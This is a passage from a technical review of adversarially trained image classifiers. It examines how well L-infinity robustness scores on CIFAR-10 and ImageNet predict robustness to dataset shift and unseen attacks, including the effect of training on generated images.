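| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 66.2% | 42.7% | 23.5 | 65% |
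| Carmon and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.8% | 36.7% | 23.1 | 61% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 21.0 | 60% |
| Fast adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |

(TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.)

Li and colleagues describe this pattern as diminishing returns but, as with unseen attacks, any conversion rate below 1 produces it. Subtracting the prediction of their fitted line for dataset shift from the L-infinity score gives the expected loss:

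$$\text{points lost} \approx 5.2 + 0.29 \times \text{L-infinity score}$$

The formula predicts a loss of 25.7 points for the top network and 17.8 for the bottom one, close to the actual losses. On a straight line, each extra point of L-infinity score corresponds to about 0.7 more points on shifted images, for both weak and strong networks. Returns would diminish only if the line flattened at higher scores.

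The top network also keeps a larger share of its robustness than the bottom one, so it is the better choice for new images too.

### Does ordinary accuracy explain the robustness trend?

Researchers already knew that plotting models' accuracy on new test sets against their accuracy on the original gives nearly a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared about a thousand CIFAR-10 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks. After they rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, a linear fit had an R-squared of 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2 and 0.991 for CINIC-10. Changing a model's size, training time or number of CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the same line.

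Li and colleagues reject the explanation that robustness on new images rises only because robust networks are also more accurate, and accurate networks do better on new images. They reason that a gain in either accuracy or robustness usually comes with a loss in the other.

Their own results give this reply little support. A trade-off would produce a negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness on shifted CIFAR-10 images, but they found no evident correlation. Even the lack of correlation comes mainly from networks they trained themselves that were accurate but not very robust. Among the 20 published networks in their main results table, ordinary accuracy and L-infinity score have a correlation of 0.90.

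Comparing networks of nearly equal accuracy is a better test. Six of those 20 networks have ordinary accuracy between 87% and 89%. One is the HAT network, whose robustness collapses under noise. The other five are listed below.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | L-infinity score | Robustness on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% | 35.5% |
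| Adversarial weight perturbation, WideResNet-28-10 | 88.2% | 69.8% | 60.1% | 38.2% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 69.2% | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-106-16 | 88.5% | 70.6% | 64.8% | 41.4% |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 88.7% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 42.7% |

From the top row to the bottom, the L-infinity score rises by 9.5 points and robustness on shifted images by 7.2, while accuracy on shifted images hardly changes. A line through these five networks has a slope of about 0.75, close to the 0.71 for the whole collection. Five networks are a small sample, but higher accuracy can't explain a trend this steep among them. So Li and colleagues are probably right that the robustness line is a separate finding, even though their argument from the trade-off is weak.

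### ImageNet networks on new photographs, video and art

On CIFAR-10, gains in L-infinity robustness carry over to new images mostly when those images are attacked. Much of the evidence on whether adversarial training also helps on new images that are not attacked comes from ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained ones. They measured effective robustness relative to a line fitted to normally trained networks, with accuracy on unattacked images on both axes.

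ImageNetV2 repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure with new photographs, much as CIFAR-10.1 does for CIFAR-10. The correlation between effective robustness under norm-bounded attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, so resistance to attacks did not help predict which networks would do unusually well on new photographs.

Adversarially trained networks did better on video, averaging 6.7 points above the line on one dataset and 4.9 on another. Taori and colleagues counted a network as correct only if it correctly labelled a frame and all its neighbours, up to ten on either side. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so this test is closer to a small-budget attack than the other natural shifts are.

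These networks were usually no more accurate than normally trained ones, even when they were above the line. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the normally trained ResNet-50 on the first video dataset and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. They lost less accuracy between frames but started from a lower accuracy.

On ImageNet-R, the source of CIFAR10-R, adversarial training can sometimes raise accuracy as well. One adversarially trained network, with added layers that smooth its internal responses, was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its normally trained counterpart. It may have done well because adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail, and the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R often keep an object's shape but lose its natural texture.

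Only training on larger and more varied data brought gains on several of the natural shifts, and even that didn't always work. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged, so the number of images alone doesn't seem to matter. In later work that supports this, Fang and colleagues traced the unusual robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, mainly to the diversity of its training data, according to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023).

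The ImageNetV2 result probably applies to CIFAR-10, because Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on new photographs follows ordinary accuracy rather than the L-infinity score. The loss of accuracy on video may not apply, because the 2023 L-infinity leader has an ordinary accuracy of 93.2%, less than two points below RobustBench's normally trained network. Even a small gain in effective robustness could therefore make it more accurate than that network on shifted images. Neither Li and colleagues nor Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on video.

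### Reliance on backgrounds

The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new test sets can fail when a cue that helps on the old images misleads on the new ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. The datasets included tissue images from different hospitals and images of birds against changed backgrounds. The paper also cites CIFAR-10-Neg, a subset of images on which classifiers do worse as their ordinary accuracy rises.

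Adversarial training could make such failures more likely by increasing a network's reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that predicts a number from two kinds of feature. Core features determine the answer, while spurious ones, such as the background, are merely correlated with it. Under attack with budget ε, the average loss is

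$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

Here θ is the list of weights, σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The norm ‖θ‖_q measures how much an attacker can move the prediction. For L2 attacks it is the L2 length of the weights, and for L-infinity attacks it is the sum of their absolute values.

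Suppose a model moves half its weight from a core feature to a background feature, changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. The L2 length of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71, so the model becomes harder to attack under L2. The sum of their absolute values stays at 1, so the model is no harder to attack under L-infinity. Spreading the weight helps against L-infinity attacks only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the core one, because a smaller weight on it then has the same effect on the prediction.

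Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five L2 and five L-infinity budgets. They used ImageNet-9, in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for the normally trained networks in nine of the ten L2-trained networks, but in only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. This is weak evidence that L-infinity training has any consistent effect.

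On Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L-infinity-trained networks were more sensitive to a mismatched background than their normally trained counterparts. Sensitivity mostly grew with the training budget.

The result was similar on ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes that show household objects in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share of their ordinary accuracy than normal networks did. On corrupted images, which leave the link between object and background intact, both kinds of network kept about the same share. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may not be the only cause of the difference.

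Moayeri and colleagues ran one experiment on CIFAR-10 and deliberately added a misleading cue. They tinted most training images from five classes slightly red and most from the other five slightly green, then tested networks on images tinted in the same way. As the tint became a more reliable cue, accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy without an attack. A network can therefore score better under attack by using a cue that would fail on images from elsewhere.

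Real CIFAR-10 images have natural cues of this kind, since ships are usually on water and airplanes are often in the sky. CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 probably contain the same cues, so strong results on them don't rule out heavy reliance on backgrounds. CIFAR10-R may remove more of these cues, because a drawing can have a plain background, but it also changes the style of the object.

Later theory makes the effect of L-infinity training less clear. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to create attacked data, and trained a second classifier on that data. L-infinity perturbations often reduced reliance on the spurious feature when it was only moderately correlated with the class. When the correlation was very strong, they still reduced this reliance if the core feature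 was easier to classify by than the spurious one. L2 perturbations brought no consistent benefit. All the experiments used artificial data with two features, and Wang, Pan and Wang note that it is hard to measure how easily real images can be classified by a given feature.

The training data may matter more than the type of attack used in training. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites work finding that a model's reliance on spurious features depends more on its training data than on its training method. Testing the top models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on images with swapped backgrounds, as ImageNet-9 does, would show directly whether models with higher L-infinity scores rely more on the background.

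## What a correlation across published models can and cannot show

A linear correlation across hundreds of networks is good evidence that networks with high L-infinity scores, as a group, beat those with low scores on other tests. It is much weaker evidence about which of two leading networks is better, or about how a new way of raising the L-infinity score would affect results on other tests. The correlations in OODRobustBench also depend heavily on networks nobody would deploy, because most of the collection is weaker networks that Li and colleagues trained themselves.

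### How the fit changes without the weaker networks

Li and colleagues checked how much those networks matter. They refitted the lines each time they raised their cut-off for combined ordinary and robust accuracy, and also fitted lines to the published networks alone.

For L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks, R-squared fell for L2 attacks, ReColor, CIFAR10-R and several corruptions, including noise, fog and contrast.

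R-squared could have fallen for two reasons. The remaining networks have more similar scores, which lowers R-squared even if every network stays as close to the line as before. They also come from more varied training methods, which could scatter them further from the line. Li and colleagues favour the second reason, pointing out that every collapse under noise occurred in a published network. R-squared alone can't separate the two effects, but the typical distance from the line, in points, would.

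For L2-trained networks, dropping the weak ones improved the fit for most unseen attacks, because the published networks and those trained in-house fall on different trend lines.

### Why a good line can order the leaders badly

Statisticians call the first effect range restriction. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers split the patients by body mass index, found weak correlations in the middle groups and concluded that the relationship was weak or missing there. Bland and Altman reply that any narrow slice of the data gives a lower correlation, while the fitted line stays the same apart from random variation.

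The size of the effect follows from a formula. If b is the slope of the line, σ the standard deviation of the L-infinity scores and s the standard deviation of the networks' distances from the line, then

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}$$

The line for robustness under dataset shift has a slope of 0.71. If networks typically lie 1 point from that line and their L-infinity scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, R-squared is 0.95. Among the ten highest-scoring networks, the standard deviation is only 1.9 points, so R-squared drops to about 0.65 with the same line and scatter.

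Under the same assumptions, and if the scatter is normally distributed, a network that leads another by 10 points in L-infinity score is almost certain to be more robust on shifted images. The chance is about 93% for a 3-point lead and about 69% for a 1-point lead. Many steps up the leaderboard are smaller than 1 point.

The same is true of language-model benchmarks. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 50 benchmarks and found that two can agree well across a wide range of models but still disagree about the best few. They recommend using at least ten models and reporting agreement separately for models of similar rank.

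The L-infinity score orders the leading networks badly, but it is still useful for identifying them. Nine of the ten networks with the highest L-infinity scores are also in OODRobustBench's overall top ten, which is ranked by average robustness under dataset shift and threat shift. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it orders the people it admitted, and the same objection applies to judging the L-infinity score only by how well it orders the leaders.

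### The ten highest L-infinity scores

The order within that group is less reliable. The table shows each network's result on both kinds of test, with its rank among the ten in brackets. DKL and DyART are training methods, and RobustResNet is a network design, all from 2023.

| Network | L-infinity score | Robustness under dataset shift | Six-attack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% (1) | 44.4% (1) | 35.8% (3) |
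| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5% (2) | 43.3% (2) | 46.7% (1) |
| DKL, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.7% (3) | 42.4% (6) | 35.4% (4) |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% (4) | 42.3% (7) | 35.2% (5) |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.7% (5) | 42.6% (4) | 33.6% (8.5) |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, generated images | 66.2% (6) | 42.7% (3) | 33.6% (8.5) |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs | 66.0% (7) | 42.5% (5) | 34.0% (6) |
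| RobustResNet, WideResNet-A4 | 65.8% (8) | 41.7% (8) | 33.3% (10) |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-106-16 | 64.8% (9) | 41.4% (9) | 33.9% (7) |
| DyART, WideResNet-28-10 | 64.7% (10) | 39.6% (10) | 37.0% (2) |

With n networks, and d the difference between a network's two ranks, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared rank differences add up to 32 for dataset shift, which gives a rank correlation of 0.81, and to 98.5 for threat shift, which gives 0.40.

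DyART alone contributes 64 of that 98.5, because it ranks tenth by L-infinity score and second on the six attacks. Without it, the rank correlation rises to 0.80 for threat shift and falls to 0.73 for dataset shift, so threat shift now has the higher correlation.

DyART, the network from Xu and colleagues, may not belong in second place, because MM5 overestimated its robustness. If the four non-norm attacks are also too weak against it, its six-attack average is too high. But nobody has shown that they are too weak, and dropping a network because it spoils a correlation is bad practice.

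The 0.81 correlation is also uncertain. The networks ranked third to seventh under dataset shift are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. Counting them as tied would raise the correlation to about 0.94. Even if the ten networks were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for threat shift and 0.3 to 0.95 for dataset shift. Ten networks are too few to tell whether the L-infinity score orders the leaders better under one kind of shift than the other.

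### Shared causes and shared recipes

Two scores can rise together because a third factor raises both. Bland and Altman mention the correlation between schoolchildren's shoe size and their spelling ability, which both increase with age. For robust networks, the third factor could be ordinary accuracy, extra training images or the amount of computation.

The most robust networks on the leaderboard have higher ordinary accuracy than the rest. *VanillaBench* covers 98 networks from the L-infinity ranking. Their ordinary accuracy is on average 12.0 points below that of the best undefended network, but the gap is 5.9 points for the ten most robust.

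Accuracy can't explain the whole correlation, since robustness on shifted images still rises with L-infinity score among the five published networks of nearly equal accuracy compared earlier. But those five differ in size. The two with the lowest L-infinity scores have about 36 million parameters each, and the two with the highest have 415 million and 267 million. Matching networks on accuracy, size, data and training time at once would leave almost none to compare.

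Someone designing a new defence needs to know why the scores are correlated, although someone choosing between existing networks does not. If larger networks and more training images raise both the L-infinity score and scores on other tests, a new loss function may still raise the L-infinity score alone, even if the correlation across past networks is strong.

Across language models, scores on tests with little in common can still correlate strongly. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* give a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks from different ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research. It attributes such inflated values to the choice of models rather than to a meaningful relationship between the tests.

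The networks in OODRobustBench are also far from independent. Li and colleagues took 20 network designs and trained each 15 times against L-infinity attacks. These make up about 300 of the 396 L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Eight of the 15 runs for each design use the same PGD training and differ only in batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). If a design does unusually well on foggy images, all of its versions probably do, so 15 versions are much weaker evidence than 15 unrelated networks.

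Some of the published networks also share authors. Six of the ten in the table come from Wang, Rebuffi, Gowal and their colleagues, and Gowal also contributed to Rebuffi's work.

### What the averages hide

The conversion rate of 0.47 for threat shift is an average over six attacks, and possibly none of them has a rate close to it. When one fits every line to the same networks, the slope for the average equals the average of the slopes, so the six rates must add up to about 2.8. StAdv and LPA contribute almost nothing to that sum. The rate for L2 attacks is about 0.6, judging by the eleven networks that Scionis and colleagues tested. That leaves about 2.2 for the larger L-infinity budget, ReColor and PPGD together, or roughly 0.7 each on average.

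The average therefore depends on the choice of attacks. If Li and colleagues had used a second pixel-moving attack instead of ReColor, the conversion rate might have been near 0.35 for the same networks. For a designer who expects attacks on colour, the ReColor rate is more useful than the average, as is the StAdv rate for one who expects distortions of shape.

An average can also hide relationships. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 ImageNet models on 105 tests of visual behaviour, brain similarity and task performance. The average score on the behavioural tests explained at most 6% of the variation in robustness, but some individual tests predicted it much better. Every category contained some tests that correlated positively with robustness and others that correlated negatively.

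### Is the collection varied enough?

Li and colleagues defend their linear trends by comparing their 706 networks with the 39 that Croce and colleagues tested on three shifts. All 39 were ResNets or WideResNets, and Li and colleagues argue that a linear trend in so narrow a setting is neither surprising nor a reliable basis for prediction. Their 706 networks cover many more designs, training methods and kinds of data augmentation.

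The larger collection has a wide range of scores, which makes the slope easier to estimate, and testing on 23 dataset shifts reveals exceptions, such as fog, that testing on three could have missed. The defence is convincing where R-squared stays high among published networks alone.

For the other shifts, most of the variety comes from the 20 network designs, but Li and colleagues found that differences in design affect the correlations less than differences in training do. Their own networks use only four closely related versions of adversarial training. Without those networks, just under 100 L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks remain. That is still more than twice RobustBench's 39, but several of the lines fit these remaining networks less well.

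Teney and colleagues showed that a trade-off can exist within individual networks but not appear when many networks are plotted together. They took ten networks trained on tissue images and retrained the last layer of each many times, with different random seeds and for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, accuracy on images from new hospitals fell as accuracy on images from familiar ones rose. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, the plot no longer showed this trade-off. They warn that different designs often behave alike, so testing many designs is not enough. Their study measured accuracy without an attacker, and nobody has found a similar reversal for the L-infinity score.

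### Extending the line to a perfect score

Li and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical network with an L-infinity score of 100%. The lines predict 66% robustness under dataset shift and an average of 52% over the six unseen attacks. Predictions for individual shifts range from nearly 0% to 100%. On ImageNet, the prediction for dataset shift is only 43%. They treat these figures as approximate upper limits for existing methods and conclude that better L-infinity scores alone are unlikely to bring high robustness elsewhere.

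A fitted line predicts an average, and some networks lie well above it, so calling its prediction an "upper limit" is too strong. Adaptive smoothing lies 9.4 points above the threat-shift line, if its result is genuine.

The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight for another 30 points, and there is slight evidence from the leading networks that it doesn't. A line fitted to the ten networks in the table has a slope of 0.55 for dataset shift and reaches about 60% at a perfect score. Without DyART, the slope falls to 0.42 and the prediction to about 56%. Ten related networks spanning six points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the result changes noticeably with the choice of networks.

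A perfect L-infinity score may not be desirable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly label only about 90% of attacked images. If so, 90% is a more sensible endpoint than 100%. The original lines predict 59% under dataset shift and 47% under threat shift for a model with that L-infinity score.

About 19 of the 34 points that a network with a perfect L-infinity score is predicted to lose under dataset shift come from images it would misclassify even without an attack. Such a network would also have perfect ordinary accuracy, and the line for ordinary accuracy then predicts 81% accuracy on shifted images. Better recognition of unfamiliar images could recover those 19 points without any advance in adversarial training.

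Nobody seems to have run these tests on the networks that have led since 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the L-infinity ranking in several norms, but the strongest was the 2023 leader. The 2024 leader has an L-infinity score of 73.7%, for which the fitted lines predict 47% robustness under dataset shift and 39% on the six attacks. The flatter trend among the top networks, excluding DyART, predicts 45% under dataset shift, so testing the 2024 leader alone would be a useful, though not decisive, check on whether the relationship flattens at high L-infinity scores.

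## Comparisons that change only the training data

Adding generated images to the training data of a large CIFAR-10 network raised its L-infinity score by 9 points, its robustness on shifted images by 7 points and its average accuracy under six unseen attacks by 4 points. The lines fitted across hundreds of models predict these gains almost exactly, so the relationship they describe seems to be causal, at least for changes in training data.

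### Why adversarial training runs short of images

An adversarially trained classifier has to learn much more from the same 50,000 images than an ordinary one, because it must label each image correctly and also give the same answer for every allowed change to that image. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that the number of images a robust model needs can grow as a power of the number of input values.

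With too few training images, a network memorises how to resist attacks on those images. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting in 2020. After a certain point in training, robustness keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on a few held-out images.

Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 models for 400 epochs each, varying the number of generated images. An epoch always contained 50,000 images, so every run took the same amount of training.

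| Generated images | Best epoch | L-infinity score at best epoch | L-infinity score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robustness at the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on the training set than on the test set. With 500,000 generated images, overfitting had practically disappeared, and increasing the number to 50 million added less than 2 points.

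Longer training helps only when there are enough images to train on. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the score from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best score from 54.6% to 53.1%.

### How generated images enter training

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe the method they used. They start with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. Theirs, called DDPM, had seen only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They draw a million or more pictures from it and label each with an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness of its own but is right on 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Finally, they mix the new pictures with the real ones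 and run adversarial training on both:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,\hat{y})\right]$$

Here ŷ is the classifier's label for a generated image, and α is the weight on real images. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.3 for a million generated images and to 0.2 for larger sets. They skip the labelling step because their diffusion model generates images of a requested class.

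This success is surprising because the diffusion model has no information beyond the original training set. Gowal and colleagues argue that its images fill the gaps between the training images. They found the nearest neighbour of each generated image, using another network's features to compare images. When they generated images by blending pairs of training images, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For DDPM's images both figures were 29%, so these images resemble unseen images as much as training images.

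Better generated images help more, but even crude ones raise the L-infinity score. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to each class and sampled blurry smears of colour from it. Adding these to the training data raised the score by 0.9 points, compared with 6.3 for DDPM's images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images and no real ones scored 58.4%, about 4 points more than the same design trained only on real images. Poor labels also did less damage than one might expect. A WideResNet-70-16 still reached 59.8% when the classifier used for labelling was only 74% accurate.

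### From found photographs to generated ones

The method grew out of work with real photographs. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 pictures from Tiny Images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained ten WideResNet-28-10 networks with these photographs and ten without. The average L-infinity score was 58.4% with them and 50.8% without, and repeat runs varied by about a quarter of a point. However, the training schedules differed, and the networks with extra photographs processed about twice as many images in total.

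The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, which gave researchers more reason to use a substitute. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) added a million images generated by a DDPM to the training set of a WideResNet-70-16, which raised its score from 57.1% to 63.6%. Later that year the same group reached 66.1% with 100 million generated images. Sehwag and colleagues (2022) also trained on generated images and got 60.6% with a smaller WideResNet-34-10.

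Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training code but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. With a million images, 400 epochs and a WideResNet-28-10, they got an L-infinity score of 63.4%, compared with 61.5% for Pang and colleagues' DDPM-based recipe with the same image count and training length. Image quality is usually measured by FID, the distance between a recognition network's features for generated images and for real ones, so lower is better. When Wang and colleagues stopped EDM after 5 steps instead of 20, FID worsened from 1.8 to 35.5 and the L-infinity score fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. A better FID doesn't always bring more robustness, though. Gowal and colleagues got less robustness from StyleGAN2, another kind of image generator, than from DDPM, although StyleGAN2 had the better FID.

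Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 2024 record model on still more images. The 2025 transformer scored higher with fewer images, so something other than the number of images explains its lead.

### One network with and without extra images

The best test of whether these gains carry over compares three WideResNet-70-16 networks from two studies by Gowal and colleagues. One was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, one on CIFAR-10 plus 100 million DDPM-generated images, and one on CIFAR-10 plus photographs from Tiny Images. Li and colleagues evaluated all three on OODRobustBench.

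| Measure | CIFAR-10 only | With generated images | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity score (MM5) | 57.24% | 66.24% | 66.03% |
| Robustness under dataset shift | 35.90% | 42.76% | 42.58% |
| Six-attack average | 29.39% | 33.65% | 34.00% |
| Distance from line, dataset shift | +0.30 | +0.74 | +0.71 |
| Distance from line, threat shift | −2.18 | −2.13 | −1.67 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 85.29% | 88.74% | 91.10% |
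| Accuracy on shifted images | 66.98% | 70.68% | 73.24% |

Generated images raised the L-infinity score by 9.00 points, robustness under dataset shift by 6.86 and the six-attack average by 4.26. The conversion rates are therefore

$$\frac{6.86}{9.00} \approx 0.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4.26}{9.00} \approx 0.47$$

The trend lines across all L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 networks have slopes of 0.71 and 0.47. Effective robustness rose by only 0.44 points for dataset shift and 0.05 for threat shift, so the generated images moved the network along the existing trend rather than above it.

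This partly addresses the concern that network size explains the correlation, because the network design is fixed here and the other results still rise at the usual rate.

Accuracy without an attack also improved, by 3.5 points on ordinary images and 3.7 points on shifted ones. The network trained on extra photographs gained more, 5.8 and 6.3 points, although its L-infinity score is no higher. As in the larger collection, accuracy on shifted images rises with accuracy on ordinary images.

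The two networks also differed in training length. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of earlier work, the one without extra images trained for 200 epochs and the one with generated images for 2,000. Longer training would probably not have helped the first network, given what happened to the smaller one at 800 epochs, but the 9-point gain comes from both the additional images and the longer training they make possible. One million DDPM images and 400 epochs were enough to gain about 6.4 of those points.

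There is also only one network of each kind, and in both studies it was the better of two on held-out images. Repeat runs of smaller networks have standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so chance can't explain a 9-point gain. But it could easily explain the gap between 0.76 and 0.71, because the conversion rate for dataset shift is uncertain by almost 0.1 if every result in the table varies by 0.4 points from run to run.

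Li and colleagues leave a bigger gap in the evidence by giving only each network's average over the six unseen attacks. If StAdv and LPA contributed as little here as they do across the whole collection, accuracy under the other four attacks must have risen by about 6.4 points on average. Gowal and colleagues tested each network only in the norm it was trained for, so their papers don't supply the missing results. Croce and Hein's L2 result is for the version with extra photographs, and a useful comparison would need the same test on the version without them.

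The networks that Wang and colleagues trained with 0 to 50 million generated images would make a better experiment than any of these. They share one design, one training length and one code base, and their L-infinity scores span 10 points. Running L2, StAdv and corruption tests on them would show how training data alone affects each result, but nobody seems to have run these tests.

### Better generated images

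A second comparison is between Wang and colleagues' record network and Gowal and colleagues' network trained with generated images. Both have the same architecture and were trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues used 50 million images generated by EDM instead of 100 million generated by DDPM, though details such as the learning rate also changed.

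The L-infinity score rose by 4.5 points, the six-attack average by 2.2 and robustness under dataset shift by 1.6. Each point gained on the L-infinity score came with 0.48 points on the six-attack average, which matches the trend line, but only 0.37 points under dataset shift, about half of what the trend line predicts.

One possible reason is that generated images with a lower FID are closer to CIFAR-10's training set, which may not help on pictures from elsewhere. But accuracy on shifted images without an attack rose by 5.3 points, more than the 4.5-point rise in ordinary accuracy, which would be surprising if the network had specialised in CIFAR-10. The L2-trained networks don't show such a low rate either. The L2 score rose by 4.6 points and robustness under dataset shift by 4.0, a rate of 0.88, between Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 with a million DDPM pictures and Wang and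 colleagues' with 50 million from EDM. The 0.37 is therefore mainly a reason to test more pairs of networks.

All of these diffusion models were trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Images generated by a model trained on more varied data might help more on unfamiliar images, and a result on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, hints at this. Wang and colleagues got an L-infinity score of 23.4% there using images from a diffusion model trained on TinyImageNet, and 31.3% using images from one trained on all of ImageNet. However, TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second model's training data may have included some of the test images.

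More training data alone probably won't make a model broadly robust. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 large vision models on tests that include masks, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times more training data was associated with a drop of only about 3.2% in the attacks' success rate, and some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than others trained on far more data. These are again correlations across published models, on tasks very different from CIFAR-10.

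### Do real photographs carry over better?

Li and colleagues compare Gowal and colleagues' networks and conclude that real photographs have no clear advantage over generated images, except that they raise effective robustness under threat shift more. This exception is based on a difference of 0.46 points, and in two other pairs in their own results, generated images raise it more.

Both pairs are WideResNet-70-16 networks from Rebuffi and colleagues. In the L-infinity-trained pair, the network trained with extra photographs has the higher L-infinity score (66.7% against 64.3%), but the one trained with generated images has the higher six-attack average (34.1% against 33.6%). In the L2-trained pair, the network trained with extra photographs scores 1.9 points higher in L2 but 2.9 points lower on the unseen attacks. Real photographs therefore show no consistent advantage against unseen attacks,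 and if anything generated images protect better.

Real photographs are much more efficient than generated images. Gowal and colleagues' standard set-up used 500,000 photographs, and matching its result took 100 million DDPM images. The photographs may also have an unfair advantage under dataset shift, because they come from Tiny Images, the source of two of the four natural test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The table shows no such advantage, as both kinds of extra data have a conversion rate of 0.76.

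### Data augmentation

Augmentation alters the existing images instead of adding new ones. Almost everyone randomly crops and flips them. Cutout also blanks out a patch, CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image, and AutoAugment, IDBH and TrivialAugment change colour and shape in various ways.

For years, augmentations such as CutMix did not improve adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues made them work by combining them with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. Averaging helps most when the versions being averaged are all good, and CutMix keeps later versions from overfitting. Together they raised a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.1% to 60.1%, and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports nearly the same gain. These methods add little once the training data includes generated images. With a million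 DDPM images, CutMix added only 0.6 points, and none of the five methods that Wang and colleagues tried with EDM images beat plain cropping and flipping.

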